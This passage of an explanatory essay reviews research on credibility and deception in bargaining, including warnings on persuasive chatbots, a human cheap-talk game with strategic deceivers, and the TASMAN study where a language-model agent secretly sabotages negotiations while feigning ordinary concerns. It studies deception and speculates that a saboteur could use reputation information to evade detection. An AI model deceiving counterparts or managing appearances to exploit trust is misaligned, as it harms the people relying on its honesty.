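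Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. Among people who had strongly held the misconception, 34% abandoned it completely without a warning, compared with 22% with the strongest one. Participants who read the strongest warning wrote and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected people might simply stop engaging, but found little evidence of this.

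These experiments support the first premise of the necessity argument, that an agent's payoff depends on what its counterpart believes about it. They also show that a chatbot can keep much of its influence without information about that belief. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was not told which label its listener had seen, and GPT-4.1 received the same instructions whether or not the listener had read a warning. Both chatbots could have detected distrust in what people wrote, but they still persuaded distrustful listeners less than others. Either they didn't detect the distrust, or they couldn't overcome it in a few messages.

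An experiment could distinguish these explanations by telling half of the chatbots what their listeners had read. If the informed chatbots recovered some of the lost influence, for example by admitting their purpose and offering sources, a credibility estimate would have helped them. Researchers should also give some chatbots false information about their listeners, to check that any gain comes from accurate information and not just a longer prompt. With about 500 people in each group, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a recovery of half the lost influence.

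### Seeming more competent than it is

The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot's intentions and honesty, but the way a model writes can also affect how competent it seems. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. When people read the model's usual explanations, they generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

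This may be one reason fact-filled political messages succeed, since a chatbot that makes 25 claims also gives long explanations. But Steyvers and colleagues asked factual questions with right answers, so their result may not apply to arguments about policy.

In a further experiment, the researchers matched the style of each explanation to the model's confidence in its answer. People's confidence then corresponded more closely to the model's accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The improvement required only a measure of how likely the answer was to be right and a rule for expressing that in words, so the model did not have to estimate how competent it seemed.

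A long explanation may therefore make a model look more competent even if the model doesn't track the impression it creates. The experiments gave no sign that the models tracked it, but they didn't collect the models' predictions of readers' confidence. Researchers could test this by having a model predict each reader's confidence in its answers and comparing the predictions with what the readers report.

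It is also uncertain whether people would discount the claims of a chatbot they knew to be unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that studies of persuasion by language models have not systematically varied how accurate people think the AI is. In most of these studies, participants have not used the chatbot before, so they cannot judge it by its past claims.

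## Repeated bargaining, where past claims affect future trust

When the same two people bargain repeatedly, each can judge the other by past claims. A seller who invents a rival offer may get a better price today but find next month that the buyer doubts everything she says. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how trust develops over repeated dealings. The listener doesn't know the speaker's motives and can learn about them only from what she does. She becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, and at some point she may gain by exploiting that trust to deceive him.

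In such models, an agent's reputation is the probability its counterpart assigns to the agent being a certain type, such as "honest" or "opportunist". The counterpart stores this probability and revises it as evidence comes in, so the agent can have a reputation without keeping a copy.

### Honesty as an investment

Suppose a wholesaler describes every order she ships to a shop as top grade, and the shopkeeper has to pay before he sees the goods. An honest wholesaler always ships what she describes. An opportunist sometimes ships poor goods and keeps the difference, which is 10 on a small order and 100 on a large one. The shopkeeper starts by thinking the two types equally likely. If opportunists cheat on half of their small orders, one good delivery raises the probability that she is honest to

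0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

A second good delivery raises it to 4/5 and a third to 8/9, while a single bad one reduces it to zero.

Good deliveries are evidence of honesty only because opportunists sometimes cheat on small orders. To see why they would, suppose there will be one small order and then one large one. A bad delivery costs the shopkeeper twice as much as a good one earns him, so he orders only if he is at least two thirds sure that the delivery will be good. An opportunist will certainly cheat on the large order, since no order follows it.

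If opportunists always delivered the small order honestly, the shopkeeper would learn nothing from the delivery and would refuse to place the large order, so the opportunists would have done better to cheat for 10. If they always cheated on the small order, a good delivery would prove honesty, and an opportunist could earn 100 by making one and then cheating on the large order. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior when opportunists cheat on half of the small orders and the shopkeeper places the large order one time in ten after a good delivery. A good delivery then leaves the shopkeeper exactly two thirds sure that the supplier is honest, and an opportunist expects to earn 10 whether she cheats now or waits.

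She can follow this policy mechanically, like a poker program looking up its moves in a table: she tosses a coin on the small order and cheats on the large one. But the policy suits only a shopkeeper whose trust in her starts at 1/2. If his trust starts at 0.9, he will place the large order after a good delivery even if he knows that every opportunist would have delivered too. She should then always deliver the small order and cheat on the large one for 100. Tossing a coin would average only 55, so knowing her reputation would be worth 45 to her.

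A cautious partner can limit the damage by keeping early stakes low. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) analyse repeated cheap talk in which one side controls the stakes, although in their model the listener, not the speaker, has hidden motives.

### The game of suggested prices

In *Neural signatures of strategic types in a two-person bargaining game*, Bhatt, Lohrenz and colleagues (2010) studied how people manage a partner's beliefs about them. Seventy-six people each played 60 rounds as the buyer, paired with a human seller. In each round, a computer told the buyer what an imaginary item was worth, from 1 to 10. The buyer suggested a price to the seller, who then set the actual price. If that price was below the item's value, the sale went through and the buyer earned the difference. Otherwise neither side earned anything. The players saw only their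 total earnings at the end, not whether each sale had gone through.

The suggestions were cheap talk, and the seller had nothing else to go on. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Functional Architecture of the Brain Underlies Strategic Deception in Impression Management*, reanalysed the data and explain that sellers often judged a buyer's credibility from the stream of suggestions. Many buyers knew this and tried to keep up appearances. Luo and colleagues measured how much each buyer's suggestion rose when the item was worth 1 more, using the last 30 rounds, and sorted the buyers into three groups:

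| Group | Buyers | Average change in suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Incrementalists | 32 | +0.57 |
| Conservatives | 28 | +0.13 |
| Strategists | 16 | −0.68 |

According to National Geographic's *The signature of the bluffing brain*, incrementalists were fairly honest, suggesting about half of the item's value so that both sides would earn the same. Conservatives mostly suggested low prices whatever the item was worth. Strategists suggested high prices for cheap items and low prices for valuable ones. One strategist said they tried to confuse the seller "by saying the low things were high."

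What these strategies earn depends on whether the seller believes the suggestions. Suppose that all ten values are equally likely, and that a trusting seller takes each suggestion to be the item's value and charges half of it. A seller who ignores the suggestions does best by always charging 5. Leaving rounding aside, the average earnings per round are:

| Buyer's suggestion | Seller's response | Buyer earns | Seller earns |
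|---|---|---|---|
| The true value, v | Trusts it | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 11 − v | Trusts it | 3.50 | 1.40 |
| Always 1 | Ignores it | 1.50 | 2.50 |

The buyer who suggests 11 − v gives up a little on low-value items to gain more on valuable ones. For an item worth 2, he suggests 9, the seller asks for 4.50, and he loses the 1 he would have earned by being honest. For an item worth 9, he suggests 2 and pays 1 instead of 4.50. This resembles Sobel's investment in reputation, except that his claims about low-value items are also false. He can build credibility with lies because the seller never learns the true values.

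### A rule that imitates reputation management

A seller can't tell these two buyers apart, however long they play. If the items are worth 3, 9, 2, 7 and 10, the honest buyer suggests those same numbers, while the imitator suggests 8, 2, 9, 4 and 1. The seller can't see the values, so both lists look like random numbers from 1 to 10. The honest buyer suggests 8 when the item is worth 8, and the imitator suggests 8 when it is worth 3, and each happens one time in ten. The same is true of every other price, so no sequence of suggestions is evidence for one buyer over the other. The buyers would still be indistinguishable if both halved their suggestions, which is closer to what the incrementalists did.

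A varied stream does show that the buyer isn't a conservative. A seller who knew how common the three groups were would start out 42% sure that her buyer was an incrementalist, and ruling out the conservatives would make her 67% sure. The strategist therefore gains credibility by looking different from a conservative. But in the simplified game, the seller should trust the suggestions only if she is at least 81% sure that the buyer is honest, so strategists need sellers who are more trusting than that.

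A program could suggest 11 − v without representing the seller or remembering its previous suggestion. Over 60 rounds, it would still appear to be carefully managing its reputation. People seem to have been less exact, since the strategists' suggestions followed the values more loosely than the incrementalists' did, but they could still have been applying a rule loosely.

The players couldn't have learned this tactic by trial and error during the game, because they had no results to learn from. They must have brought it with them or worked it out. *Dynamic neural reconfiguration for distinct strategies during competitive social interactions* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tracked the same 76 buyers from round to round and found that 24 of them changed strategy. An estimated 5% were using strategic deception at the start and about 30% by the end. Twelve changes were towards strategic deception,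 and only one was away from it. These buyers probably considered what the seller would infer when they first thought of the tactic, but after that they could have followed it as a rule without thinking about her again.

The order in which items arrive could help separate the two explanations. Suppose a strategist gets items worth 9, 10 and 8 in a row. The rule gives suggestions of 2, 1 and 3, which make him look like a conservative. If the next item is worth 9, the rule gives 2 again, but a buyer who tracks how he looks might suggest 7, giving up some profit to make his suggestions look varied again. Three items in a row worth at least 8 should come up once or twice in 60 rounds, and experimenters could arrange more such runs.

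### What the brain scans add

Both players were in brain scanners throughout. Bhatt and colleagues found that strategists had a different pattern of activity in two regions near the front of the brain, the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the left Brodmann area 10, when they were being deceptive. Activity in a third region, the right temporoparietal junction, rose and fell with the profit players expected, but only in strategists.

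Researchers associate the temporoparietal junction with understanding other people's beliefs, which suggests that strategists thought hardest about the seller when the most money was at stake. But National Geographic notes that researchers also associate it with switching attention between goals. They have linked the two frontal regions to memory, self-control and keeping long-term goals in mind. Somebody who was only subtracting from 11 and resisting the urge to say the true number might use all of these.

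Luo and colleagues examined how activity in one brain region predicted later activity in another. Three regions influenced Brodmann area 10 more strongly in strategists than in the other groups. A program that used these connections to identify strategists classified 61 of the 76 buyers correctly (80%), but labelling no one a strategist would have been correct for 60. When the program also used the level of activity in each region, it classified 65 buyers correctly.

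The connections still carried some information, since the program generally gave strategists higher scores than other buyers. But Luo and colleagues call their results suggestive, partly because methods for inferring influence from brain scans are at an early stage. They also found no relationship between the strength of the connections and what buyers earned, which is some reason to doubt that strategists earned much more than everybody else.

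Another experiment included feedback. In *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought*, Xiang, Ray and colleagues (2012) analysed 195 pairs of people who played ten rounds of a trust game. In each round, the investor had $20 and could send any part of it to the trustee. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the trustee chose how much to return. If the trustee returns half, an investor who sends all $20 ends the round with $30, while one who sends $5 ends with $22.50.

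Xiang and colleagues fitted a model to sort investors by how deeply they seemed to reason about the trustee. The 102 investors at level 0 began with low offers and kept them low. The 49 at level 1 and the 44 at level 2 began with high offers and kept them high, except that those at level 2 cut theirs near the end, when keeping the trustee's trust mattered less. In the model, level-2 investors compare each offer with what they think the trustee expects from them, which is a second-order belief about their own generosity.

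Investors at levels 1 and 2 earned more than those at level 0, but those at level 2 earned no more than those at level 1. The higher earnings at levels 1 and 2 don't show that modelling a partner increases earnings, because Xiang and colleagues inferred the levels from the offers, and high offers earn more from a cooperative trustee whatever the reason for making them. An investor could also follow the rule "start high and cut back at the end" without modelling the trustee's mind.

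### Five negotiators and a saboteur

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, ran a similar test on language models, which had to work out whom to trust over a series of negotiations. In their game, TASMAN, the same five agents negotiate over 20 projects. Each deal covers five issues with four options apiece, which makes 1,024 possible packages, and needs four of the five votes. Four of the agents want a deal, though some hold out for more than their minimum. The fifth, Aviation Safety, pretends to have ordinary concerns but secretly wants every negotiation to fail. In each game, between seven and ten packages are good enough for all four honest agents, who can pass one without the saboteur if they all vote for it.

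After each game, every agent rates its trust in each of the others from 0 to 1, starting from 0.5. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- **Beta reputation:** The agent counts each party's good and bad acts, and software calculates trust as (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2). Three good acts and one bad one give 0.67. The software also scales the counts and gives less weight to older games.
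- **Rubric:** The agent scores five kinds of behaviour, such as how often a party cast the vote that sank a proposal.
- **Free-form:** The agent chooses its own criteria. The models mostly chose consistency and willingness to compromise.

With the rubric and free-form methods, new trust is 70% of the old trust score plus 30% of the rating for the latest game. If a party is rated 0.1 in every game, its trust score falls from 0.5 to 0.38 after one game and to 0.17 after five. The agents carry only these scores from game to game, not transcripts.

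The agents identified the saboteur quickly. By the fifth game, in the setting with two hard bargainers, honest agents ranked it below all other parties in at least 82.5% of their assessments, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best method depended on the model. Over all 20 games, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with its own criteria and Grok 4.1 Fast usually did best with the rubric, while beta reputation was reliable for both.

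Knowing who the saboteur was did not by itself produce more deals. When agents saw their trust scores without advice on using them, the share of games that ended in agreement did not rise significantly for either model. In other runs, the prompt also explained what the scores meant and how to use them in proposals and votes. This guidance made a large difference to Grok when there was only one hard bargainer. These are the shares of games that ended in a deal, compared with 45.5% when agents had no trust scores:

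| Grok's use of trust scores | Beta reputation | Rubric | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores without guidance | 35.5% | 37.0% | 45.0% |
| The same scores with guidance added | 66.0% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Guidance from the start | 68.5% | 58.0% | 68.5% |

The largest gain over having no scores was therefore 23 percentage points. The middle row shows that the gain came from using the scores better, since guidance helped about as much with scores that agents had formed without it. But guidance also needed accurate scores. When Sarker and colleagues fixed every score at 0.5, 49.0% of games ended in a deal, and with random scores, 55.5% did. Neither figure is significantly different from 45.5%.

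In the failures, an honest party had often made a proposal that was good enough for all the others, but one hard bargainer voted against it along with the saboteur. The hard bargainer usually knew whom to distrust, but it almost never noticed that its own vote would decide the outcome because the saboteur was sure to vote no. With guidance, Grok's hard bargainers accepted more of these proposals, often on the grounds that the saboteur would keep blocking.

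Small changes in how honest voters vote have a large effect on how many proposals pass, because three of them have to agree with the proposer. If each accepts a workable proposal 58% of the time and the saboteur never does, about 20% of such proposals pass. At 67%, 30% pass. With free-form scores and guidance, the share of workable honest proposals that passed rose by about that much, from 19.5% to 30.2%.

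The 23-point gain came from one model in one setting. Gemini identified the saboteur at least as well as that model did but gained at most 16 points, and its gain was not significant when there were two hard bargainers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 Mini already reached a deal in about 95% of games without trust scores, so they had little to gain.

### Trust in others and trust in oneself

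Each TASMAN agent stored how much it trusted the others, but not how much they trusted it. At the start of a new game, an honest party might know its own distrust of Aviation Safety but not whether the other parties distrusted it. This mattered because agents were 9 to 40 percentage points more likely to accept an offer above their minimum from a party they trusted than from one they distrusted. Some of that difference may be because trusted parties made better offers.

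Neither experiment suggests that an agent needs a persistent self-image to do well in repeated bargaining. A buyer can exploit a trusting seller for 60 rounds with one subtraction, and Grok's agents reached many more deals without storing anything about how they appeared to others. But neither experiment tested agents that had this information, so the results don't show whether it would have helped.

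Some of the agents might have made good use of an estimate of how credible they appeared. When Gemini used the rubric, most of its votes on proposals from distrusted parties involved honest hard bargainers, not the saboteur. A hard bargainer that knew the others suspected it of sabotage could have explained its objections or conceded something early. The information could have been even more useful to the saboteur, since the others had usually identified it by the fifth game and it carried no record of that into the sixth. Better tactics can also protect a reputation, since Grok was harder to detect than Gemini as the saboteur even though neither had a stored estimate of how it looked to others.

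An agent would find it difficult to work out its reputation from its own conduct. When there were two hard bargainers, Gemini's honest agents, using their own criteria, had reduced their trust in the saboteur to about 0.2 by the end. Grok's honest agents, using their own criteria without guidance, raised their trust to 0.62. With Beta reputation, trust ended between 0.42 and 0.51. The saboteur had the same instructions each time, and an estimate of its reputation based only on its own actions could not have matched all of these results.

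For an agent that deals with the same people again, a record of particular incidents may be more useful than a general self-image. In the first example, the seller's bluff about a rival earns 10 + 30q on average, compared with 20 for honesty. A buyer who caught her bluffing in March returns in June and doesn't mention it. If she has forgotten him, she may assume the average q of 0.4 and bluff for an expected 22. If his real q is 0.1, the bluff earns only 13 on average, so remembering the incident and being honest would gain her 7. She has to remember that this man caught her, which gives her little information about how the next customer will see her.

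### Where a reputation can be kept

The buyer in June also remembers what happened in March, so she can rely partly on his memory. If he interrupts her to ask for the rival's name, she can estimate q from that without recalling anything herself. This fails when he hides his doubts. TASMAN's agents kept their trust scores private, so another party could learn about the scores only from votes and public statements.

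A public record helps a seller predict how much strangers will trust her. Suppose a marketplace publishes how often each seller's claims have turned out to be true. A seller with no memory can look up her own figure before each sale, and if new buyers rely on the same figure, it will probably predict their trust better than her own memories would. It is less useful with a buyer who has his own reasons for distrust. If 49 buyers rate her honesty at 0.9 and the one she deceived rates it at 0.1, the average is still 0.88, and a seller who relied on it would bluff the buyer least likely to believe her.

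Publishing the record also gives a liar more to lose. When the wholesaler cheats on a small order, she puts one later order at risk. If ten other shops could read about it, she would be risking their orders too, so an opportunist would have more reason to deliver. But if nearly all opportunists then delivered their small orders, a clean record would be weaker evidence of honesty.

A public record can replace an agent's lasting memory of how credible it appears, but the agent may still need to estimate its credibility while bargaining. A seller who uses her rating to set q has such an estimate until the sale closes. She could instead follow a rule such as "attach photographs if the rating is below 0.8", which uses the record without requiring her to estimate what anyone believes. An agent depends on its own lasting memory mainly when it has no record to consult and its counterparts remember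 more than they reveal.

TASMAN could test this with a few changes. Sarker and colleagues could show one group of agents how much each of the others trusts them, and show a second group only a public average. A third group could write down its own prediction of that trust after each game and carry it forward, and a fourth could receive another agent's scores as a control. If the public average helped as much as the agents' own predictions, agents would not need to carry a self-image from game to game. The experiment would have to be larger than the original, in which most comparisons between conditions, based on 200 games each, had a margin of error of 7 to 14 percentage points.
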